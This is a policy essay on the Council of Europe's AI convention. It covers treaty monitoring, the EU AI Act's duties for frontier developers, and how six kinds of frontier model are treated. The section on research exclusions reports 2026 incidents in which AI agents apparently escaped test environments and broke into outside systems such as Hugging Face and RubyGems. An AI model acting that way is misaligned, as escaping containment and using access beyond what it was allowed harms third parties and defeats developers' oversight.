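GRETA's later reports on a country record what has changed since the previous visit. Typical changes are a wider criminal definition of trafficking, a new national plan, and more time for victims to recover before the authorities can deport them. The reports also often repeat earlier criticisms, especially that courts convict few traffickers and that few victims receive compensation. GRETA publishes no overall compliance rate, so nobody can compare its results directly with GRECO's.

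GREVIO's members can serve up to two four-year terms, according to europewatchdog.info's *Combating Violence against Women*. Members do not represent the Parties that elect them, and they use information from non-governmental organisations to check what governments report.

GREVIO's influence is easiest to see in rape law. The Istanbul Convention requires states to punish sexual acts without consent, but many criminal codes required proof of force or threats. GREVIO urged Denmark in 2017 and Finland in 2019 to change their definitions of rape. Denmark did so in 2020 and Finland in 2022. Sweden adopted a consent-based law in 2018, before GREVIO published its first report on the country. National campaigns in all three countries were pushing for the same change, and GREVIO probably helped most by giving campaigners an official finding to quote.

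The European Social Charter goes further, because trade unions, employers' organisations and some non-governmental organisations can complain that a state is breaking it, without having to identify an individual victim. The European Committee of Social Rights decides whether the state has breached the Charter, and the Committee of Ministers may then recommend a remedy, but neither body can force the state to act.

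In 2013 a children's charity, the Association for the Protection of All Children, used this procedure against several states that had not banned all physical punishment of children. The committee upheld most of the complaints. Ireland abolished the defence of "reasonable chastisement" in 2015, Slovenia changed its law in 2016, France in 2019 and Belgium in 2024. The same finding took between about one and nine years to have an effect, depending on the state.

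Only 16 of the 46 member states have accepted the complaints procedure, which suggests that most governments prefer to be monitored through reports they write themselves. In *Defending the acquis of the Council of Europe*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, Kox (2017) proposed extending the procedure to all member states and criticised governments for often being slow and inaccurate in turning treaties into domestic law.

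### The Budapest committee

The Cybercrime Convention Committee is the closest model for the AI convention's conference. Article 23 of the AI convention copies much of the wording that set up the committee, including the duty to consult periodically and to consider the effects of declarations and reservations.

The committee has no independent experts and cannot impose penalties, but it has achieved a good deal. It has issued guidance on how the Budapest Convention applies to new kinds of crime. It also examined how well the Parties helped one another, and found in 2014 that requests for evidence from abroad commonly took six to 24 months. The Parties then negotiated a protocol, opened for signature in May 2022, that lets investigators in one country request a subscriber's details directly from an internet company in another.

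That precedent is encouraging because a committee of governments found a fault in its treaty and wrote a remedy that affects private companies. But the governments had a strong interest in the remedy, because slow replies from abroad were damaging their own criminal investigations. No police force suffers in the same way if another country fails to supervise an AI developer.

### What the AI convention provides

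The conference has no fixed timetable. Under Article 23 of the treaty (Council of Europe), the Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The Parties should take the conference's non-binding recommendations into account in good faith, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

The Parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. Those rules will govern the format of national reports, so one government that kept objecting could stop the others from requiring detailed answers.

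Article 24 requires each Party to cover private companies in its reports, so a government that chose other measures will have to describe them. If the fifth ratification comes in 2028 or 2029, the first reports will be due between 2030 and 2032. The treaty does not require anyone to visit a country to check its report, or require the government to publish it.

The conference could make up for some of this. It can hold public hearings and propose ways to bring in outside expertise. The Parties could use these powers to set up an expert panel that reads national reports and questions governments about them. They would need either a protocol or an amendment, which every Party must accept, to give the panel a firm legal basis.

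Much therefore depends on the independent domestic oversight bodies that Parties must have. Article 26 requires these bodies to have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". A Party can assign oversight to an existing regulator. According to the explanatory report, the body may even sit inside a government department that assesses or supervises AI, provided it is separate enough from the officials it oversees.

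A 2001 protocol to Convention 108 required each Party to have a data protection authority that acted in "complete independence" and could investigate, intervene and take violations to court. Article 26 of the AI convention is less exact, leaving each government to decide which powers are necessary.

The national body's task is to oversee the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a government implements them only through a voluntary code, the body can check whether the code exists and perhaps whether companies follow it, but it has no binding rule to enforce against a developer. An EU regulator, by contrast, could enforce the AI Act with fines.

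The AI convention's lack of any complaints procedure for individuals, unions or campaign groups is a greater weakness than Article 29's reliance on negotiation to settle disputes between Parties, because individuals and such groups usually bring the cases. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments take one another to court, but they have brought only a few dozen such cases since the 1950s, mostly about wars and occupied territory.

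### HUDERIA and preparations for the conference

Governments cannot adopt the conference's rules until the treaty enters into force, so they can show little formal preparation. The explanatory report encourages Parties to invite signatories that have not yet ratified the treaty to share information about their measures, which would let the conference hear early from countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

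The most concrete preparation is HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of an AI system to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that had negotiated the treaty adopted it in November 2024. An organisation that uses it works through four stages:

1. It analyses the system's context, including its purpose, design and place of use, to decide how much assessment it needs.
2. It consults the people the system may affect.
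3. It assesses each possible harm by its scale, its scope, how far anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is.
4. It plans how to prevent or reduce the harms, and provides remedies.

The organisation repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. HUDERIA is not binding, and a Party can meet its duties under Article 16 with a different method. HUDERIA would be most useful to the conference if governments adopted it voluntarily, because their reports would then be easier to compare.

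HUDERIA works better for a system with a known purpose, such as one that ranks applicants for social housing, than for a general-purpose model. A frontier developer cannot list everyone its model may affect, and it may not know what the model can do until after training. It could apply HUDERIA to a particular product, but it would need other tests for dangerous capabilities such as finding security flaws.

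### What the largest review of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and pooled the results of the 82 with the strongest methods. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on other subjects, including human rights, the environment and security, the pooled results showed little sign of the intended effects.

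The team also compared the design features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make treaties on these other subjects more effective. The AI convention is a human rights treaty without such a mechanism, so it belongs to the group with the worst record.

The finding about enforcement is less secure than it sounds, because treaties weren't given enforcement at random. Governments accept penalties more readily on subjects where they already want to cooperate, such as trade, so treaties with enforcement might have done better even without it.

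The review may also understate what weak treaties achieve. Studies of this kind often compare countries that ratified a treaty with countries that did not. If the treaty also changes behaviour in countries that did not ratify it, the difference between the two groups shrinks and the treaty appears to have failed.

The effects of treaties are also hard to measure. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that organisations monitoring human rights had become stricter over time, so a country with a steady score might have improved. Averages can hide successes too. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, where citizens had both a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding.

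Hoffman's team found that treaties that had an effect seemed to work more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes. This research as a whole is good evidence against assuming that ratifying the AI convention will change how governments treat developers, but weaker evidence that the convention can have no influence without penalties.

### When a court borrows from a weaker treaty

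The European Court of Human Rights can give force to treaties that have no court of their own. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about a trade union, it relied partly on articles of the Social Charter that Turkey had never accepted. The court said it could use other treaties as evidence of common standards even if the state concerned had not ratified them.

*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) shows how this can lead to duties for a company. In 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, exposing him to approaches from adults. The internet provider refused to identify the person responsible, citing confidentiality, and Finnish law gave the courts no power to compel it. The Strasbourg court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life, and its judgment referred to the Budapest Convention, which did not exist when the advertisement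 appeared. By the time of the judgment, Finland had changed its law so that a court could order a provider to reveal such information.

In *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010), the father of Oxana Rantseva, a young Russian woman, complained about her death in Cyprus in 2001. She had gone there to work in a cabaret but quit within days. The cabaret's manager took her to the police, who handed her back to him, and she fell to her death from a flat that night. The human rights convention bans slavery and forced labour but does not mention trafficking. The court drew on the United Nations protocol on trafficking and the Council of Europe's 2005 convention, which Russia had never signed, to hold that the ban includes trafficking and that states must regulate businesses that can serve as a cover for it. It found that Cyprus had failed to protect Rantseva and that Russia had failed to investigate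 how traffickers recruited her.

The court could use the AI convention in the same way. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed someone in a member state that had no rules on such products. Even if the state had not ratified the convention, the victim could argue that it had failed to protect them, and cite the convention's duties on testing and risk management as the common European standard.

The argument would have limits. A government could reply that the common standard is itself loose, because the AI convention lets states choose how to deal with companies and accepts voluntary measures. In both *K.U.* and *Rantsev*, the judgment came about nine years after the events, as long a delay as in the surveillance cases. The court also has no jurisdiction over the United States or China, although it could hold a European state responsible for failing to regulate an American product sold in its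 territory.

### Influence on countries that never joined

Convention 108 influenced data protection law well beyond its own Parties. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, according to its preamble, gave substance to the convention's principles and extended them. The directive also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and many countries passed similar laws.

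In 2012, Graham Greenleaf, a privacy law specialist, compared 33 data protection laws from outside Europe with ten features typical of European rules. The average law had about seven of the ten. His count cannot separate the influence of Convention 108 from that of the EU's data protection directive, because the two share most of their principles.

The legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2021) calls the Council of Europe's part in this the "Strasbourg Effect", by analogy with the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread because companies and governments want access to the European market. Convention 108 gave governments a text to copy and a treaty to join, but the Council of Europe has no market to offer, so much of the commercial reason to do either came from the EU.

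The AI convention may follow a similar course, but it opened for signature after the AI Act had become law, whereas Convention 108 came 14 years before the directive and helped to shape it. A country that wants a model for regulating developers can therefore copy the Act directly. The convention is more likely to spread general principles, such as the duty to assess risks, to governments that find the Act too detailed.

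### The agreement with Microsoft

In October 2026 the Council of Europe also signed an agreement directly with Microsoft, in Strasbourg, on AI and responsible technological development, as Daws (2026) reported in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*. The Council of Europe (2026) described it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

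This route avoids the delays of ratification and does not depend on a government's declaration on private actors. It can reach an American company while the United States remains outside the treaty. But the conference will have no power to review what Microsoft does under the agreement.

The Council tried something similar in 2017, when it exchanged letters with Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies about respecting human rights online. The letters set up consultation but imposed no enforceable duties. The new agreement would add more if it led Microsoft to publish something outsiders could check, such as a HUDERIA assessment of one of its AI products.

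## The AI convention applied to six kinds of frontier model

For a frontier model on sale in the EU, the AI convention would add nothing to the developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. It could add duties in countries without such a law, but a government there could also meet its obligations through voluntary measures. Any assessment of a particular model has to start with the Act, because the EU has promised to carry out the convention through the Act.

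### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the AI systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative.

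Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of these models have four further duties:

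- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and misuse.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta is the notable exception among leading Western laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Although Meta refused to sign, it is still bound by the Act and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

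The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

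These powers matter most against foreign companies, which could previously decide how far to cooperate. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before getting it in June 2026 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). During the wait, a Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

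In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the Act. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or a company in the same group. A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot built on it will therefore deal mainly with one regulator. The Commission also no longer needs a formal legal act to approve a code of practice, because the codes have limited legal effect and following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

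### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If police or a relief agency later uses a military system, the Act applies to that use, and the new user must make sure that the system complies, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya also reproduces. Under the rest of the recital, reproduced on DATUREX's site, an army's use of a civilian system falls outside the Act. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer that also sells the underlying model to the public keeps its duties for that model.

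A government cannot use the exclusion to exempt every security measure from EU law. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the EU's Court of Justice can review a national measure that puts obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. A law that made developers hand over users' conversations to an intelligence service would probably face such a review.

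Two further exclusions in the Act concern research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. As Stoyanova points out, the Act, unlike the convention, is a product-safety regime, so it applies most clearly when a product is on sale.

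Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's employees use. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. But recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies usually build a model into a coding agent or research assistant with access to files and computers before giving it to staff, so ordinary staff use in the EU could trigger the duties.

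The same recital exempts purely internal processes if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission has adopted this test in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A developer whose internal model writes much of the code for its commercial products would struggle to argue that this use is not essential to them.

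Pistillo also thinks the exclusion for scientific research is narrow, partly by comparison with EU chemicals law. That law treats laboratory work under controlled conditions, with less than a tonne of a substance a year, as scientific research, and trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production as product development. By analogy, a few researchers who study a model on isolated computers are doing science, while a company whose staff use a model every day to build the next commercial one is developing a product. The comparison is useful, but no court has applied it to AI.

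The Commission holds that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). That settles when the duties begin for a model that reaches the market, but not whether they apply to one that never does. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing.

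Incidents in the summer of 2026 have made this a practical question. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, though lawyers argue that the research exclusion puts testing beyond the Office's reach. Constantin relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

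Soares also reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required on an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Commission therefore seems to regard at least some test incidents as reportable. It was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

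### The six models compared

The six models are an American company's public model on sale in the EU, the same company's unreleased model in use in the United States, that company's version for a defence ministry, a French developer's model, a model built in the United Kingdom, and a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The first table gives the answers to the five questions as of late 2026, when only the EU had ratified the convention.

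| Model | Has a relevant government ratified? | What has it reserved? | What has it declared about companies? | Does an exemption apply? | Who checks today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, public, sold in the EU | The EU, not the US | Nothing | Full application in the EU, through the AI Act | No | AI Office |
| American, internal, used in the US | No | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Perhaps, for research | California |
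| American, for a defence ministry | No | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Yes, for defence | The customer and national courts |
| French | The EU, on behalf of all its members | Nothing | Full application, through the AI Act | No | AI Office |
| British | No | Nothing, and the federal reservation is not open to it | Nothing yet | No, once released | Existing British regulators |
| Chinese, downloadable | The EU, not China | Nothing | Full application in the EU, through the AI Act | No | AI Office in the EU, Chinese authorities at home |

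The second table shows what these answers mean for the developer. "In force today" assumes that the EU and four signatories without a frontier developer are the first Parties, which is the most likely way for the convention to start. The last two columns add the developer's home state as a Party.

| Model | Duties without the convention | Added if in force today | Added if the home state ratifies with full application | Added if it ratifies with other measures |
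|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, public, sold in the EU | AI Act in the EU, SB 53 in California | None | Possibly new duties in the US | Probably none |
| American, internal, used in the US | SB 53, AI Act disputed | None | Possibly some, if the research exemption does not apply | Probably none |
| American, for a defence ministry | Contract and national law | None | None | None |
| French | AI Act | None | None, as the EU has already chosen this | None while the AI Act stands |
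| British | General British law, AI Act if sold in the EU | None | Possibly new duties in the UK | Probably none |
| Chinese, downloadable | Chinese law, AI Act in the EU | None | Possibly new duties in China | Probably none |

### The American developer's three models

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells its best model in the EU has all the systemic-risk duties under the AI Act. In California it must also follow SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk. If the convention entered into force, the EU would carry it out exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, according to the proposed decision on EU Monitor, so the company's duties would not change.

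However, the EU would have new obligations and could find it awkward to meet the Chapter IV duties on documentation and contested decisions. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so if the convention were in force today, the EU would have to rely largely on data protection law and other existing rules to show that it complied. Any complaint from another Party would be against the EU, not the developer.

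If the United States instead ratified and chose full application, the federal government would need measures for companies on every subject in Chapters II to VI. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks and serious incidents, so it would leave gaps on discrimination, on telling people that they are talking to a machine, and on complaints to an authority. Congress could fill the gaps with a statute that gave the company new duties towards its American customers. An administration that disliked regulation could instead point to consumer protection law and publish guidance. If the United States chose other measures rather than full application, it could leave some of the subjects out.

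The company's unreleased model is harder to classify. SB 53 already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act could also apply if employees in the EU, in a Dublin office for example, use the model or its output. The convention would add nothing today, because the EU's declaration does not cover a model that a company uses only in California.

If the United States ratified with full application, the result would depend on whether staff-wide use makes a model "available for use", a term the convention does not define. If staff-wide use does not count, the company would have no new duties for ordinary internal research. The exception for dangerous tests would still apply, and on this point the convention is clearer than the Act. The Act covers "testing in real world conditions", but defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose,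 which does not describe an agent breaking out of a test. The convention covers any test that a developer runs in a way that could interfere with human rights, and a test in which an agent broke into another organisation could well qualify.

The difference could also matter in Europe if a French developer's agent broke into outside systems during a test. The convention would cover the test, but the Act might not. The EU's declaration mentions only companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, so the EU could argue that it promised nothing more. Another Party could answer that the general duty to address risks from private actors still applied. The convention gives no court the power to settle the dispute, and the developer would have no new duty unless the EU changed its law.

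The convention excludes national defence, so it would not apply to the version for a defence ministry, whether American or European. Neither ratification nor a private-actor declaration would change that. If the ministry lent the system to civilian rescue services, the convention would apply to that use as the work of a public authority, provided the state had ratified it. In the EU, the AI Act would apply as well.

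### A French developer and a British one

Mistral AI, in Paris, has the same duties under the Act as its American competitors. The EU's declaration also covers France. If the EU later changed the declaration to specify other measures, Mistral's duties would stay the same unless the Act changed. A model used only inside the company is more likely to fall under the Act in Paris than in San Francisco, because its users are in the EU.

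A British developer that sold its model only at home would have far fewer duties, because the United Kingdom has no general law on AI models. The developer would have to follow data protection, equality and consumer law, and might agree to let the government's AI Security Institute test its model. The convention would add nothing if it entered into force without the United Kingdom ratifying it, even though the government signed it on the day it opened for signature.

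British ratification with full application could make a difference, because Britain has no AI Act for the convention to duplicate. The government would need measures on risk management, testing, documentation and complaints that applied to private developers. It could make the institute's voluntary tests a legal requirement, or report them unchanged to the Conference of the Parties. If it chose other measures instead, it would probably rely on existing regulators and the institute. Google DeepMind's models are also sold in the EU, so its parent company already has the same duties as the American developer.

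### A Chinese model that anyone can download

A Chinese developer such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI can publish a model's weights on a website for European companies to download and run. According to Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include making it available through a public catalogue, hub or repository. The developer doesn't have to charge for the model, as long as it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. The developer is therefore a provider under the Act, even if it has no office in the EU.

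The Act exempts some open models from documentation duties and from the need for an EU representative, but not open models with systemic risk. A developer could train a strong model with unusually little computing power and stay below 10^25 operations. The stricter duties would then apply only if the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. The Commission can ask the developer to withdraw a model, but thousands of users may already have copies. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU. A European business that adapts the model does not usually take over the provider's duties, because the Commission's guidelines require this only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The business is still responsible under the Act for any AI system it builds with the model.

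The convention would not solve these problems, since the EU would rely on the same Act. If China ratified with full application, which is unlikely, it could present its existing rules on generative AI as its way of carrying out the convention. Other governments could question that at the conference, but only Chinese authorities would still check developers in China.

### Which answer changes the result most

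Where a developer sells its model affects its duties more than any choice a government can make under the convention. An American company that withdrew its public model from the EU would lose nearly all its systemic-risk duties under the Act, whereas American ratification of the convention might leave its duties unchanged. For the first of the five questions, where a developer sells therefore deserves more attention than where it has its headquarters.

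Changing the other answers one at a time has smaller effects:

- If the home state ratified, new duties would become possible for four of the six models: the American public and internal ones, the British one and the Chinese one.
- If that state then moved from full application to other measures, it could drop some subjects for the same four. Under either choice it could avoid binding rules.
- If the United States used the federal reservation, the effect on the company would be slight.
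- If governments agreed that staff-wide use makes a model "available", only the internal model would be affected.
- If the defence exclusion did not exist, only the military version would be affected, and only in a state that had ratified.

The comparison between Paris and London supports the same conclusion. A developer in Paris can be fined 3% of its turnover for breaking rules on model safety, while one in London that sells only there cannot, even though the United Kingdom has signed the convention and France has not. This difference comes from domestic law, and the convention would reduce it only if it led the United Kingdom to pass a law it would not otherwise have passed.

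### Three misreadings

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatures to the AI convention, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but these signatures do not impose duties on companies in the signatory countries.

**Crediting the convention with what the AI Act does.** Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will put a hidden watermark in the text they generate, and OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. Both companies are doing so to comply with the AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). A government could easily present the watermark as a result of the convention, because Article 8 also mentions ways to identify AI-generated content, but the Act's rule on marking such content is older than the convention. The convention can fairly be credited with a duty only if a state introduced it after deciding to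 ratify and would not have introduced it otherwise. So far, no frontier developer has such a duty.

The EU's declaration covers companies wherever they have their headquarters, but only for what they do "in the European Union". When it ratified, the EU filed a second declaration limiting the convention to the territories where the EU's founding treaties apply, which include the Canary Islands and Réunion but not Switzerland, Britain or the United States. A developer may still find it cheaper to build one watermark or one set of safety tests for all its customers, which may benefit people in Texas or Tokyo. But it could withdraw that benefit at any time, because neither the Act nor the EU's declaration gives it a duty towards customers outside the EU.
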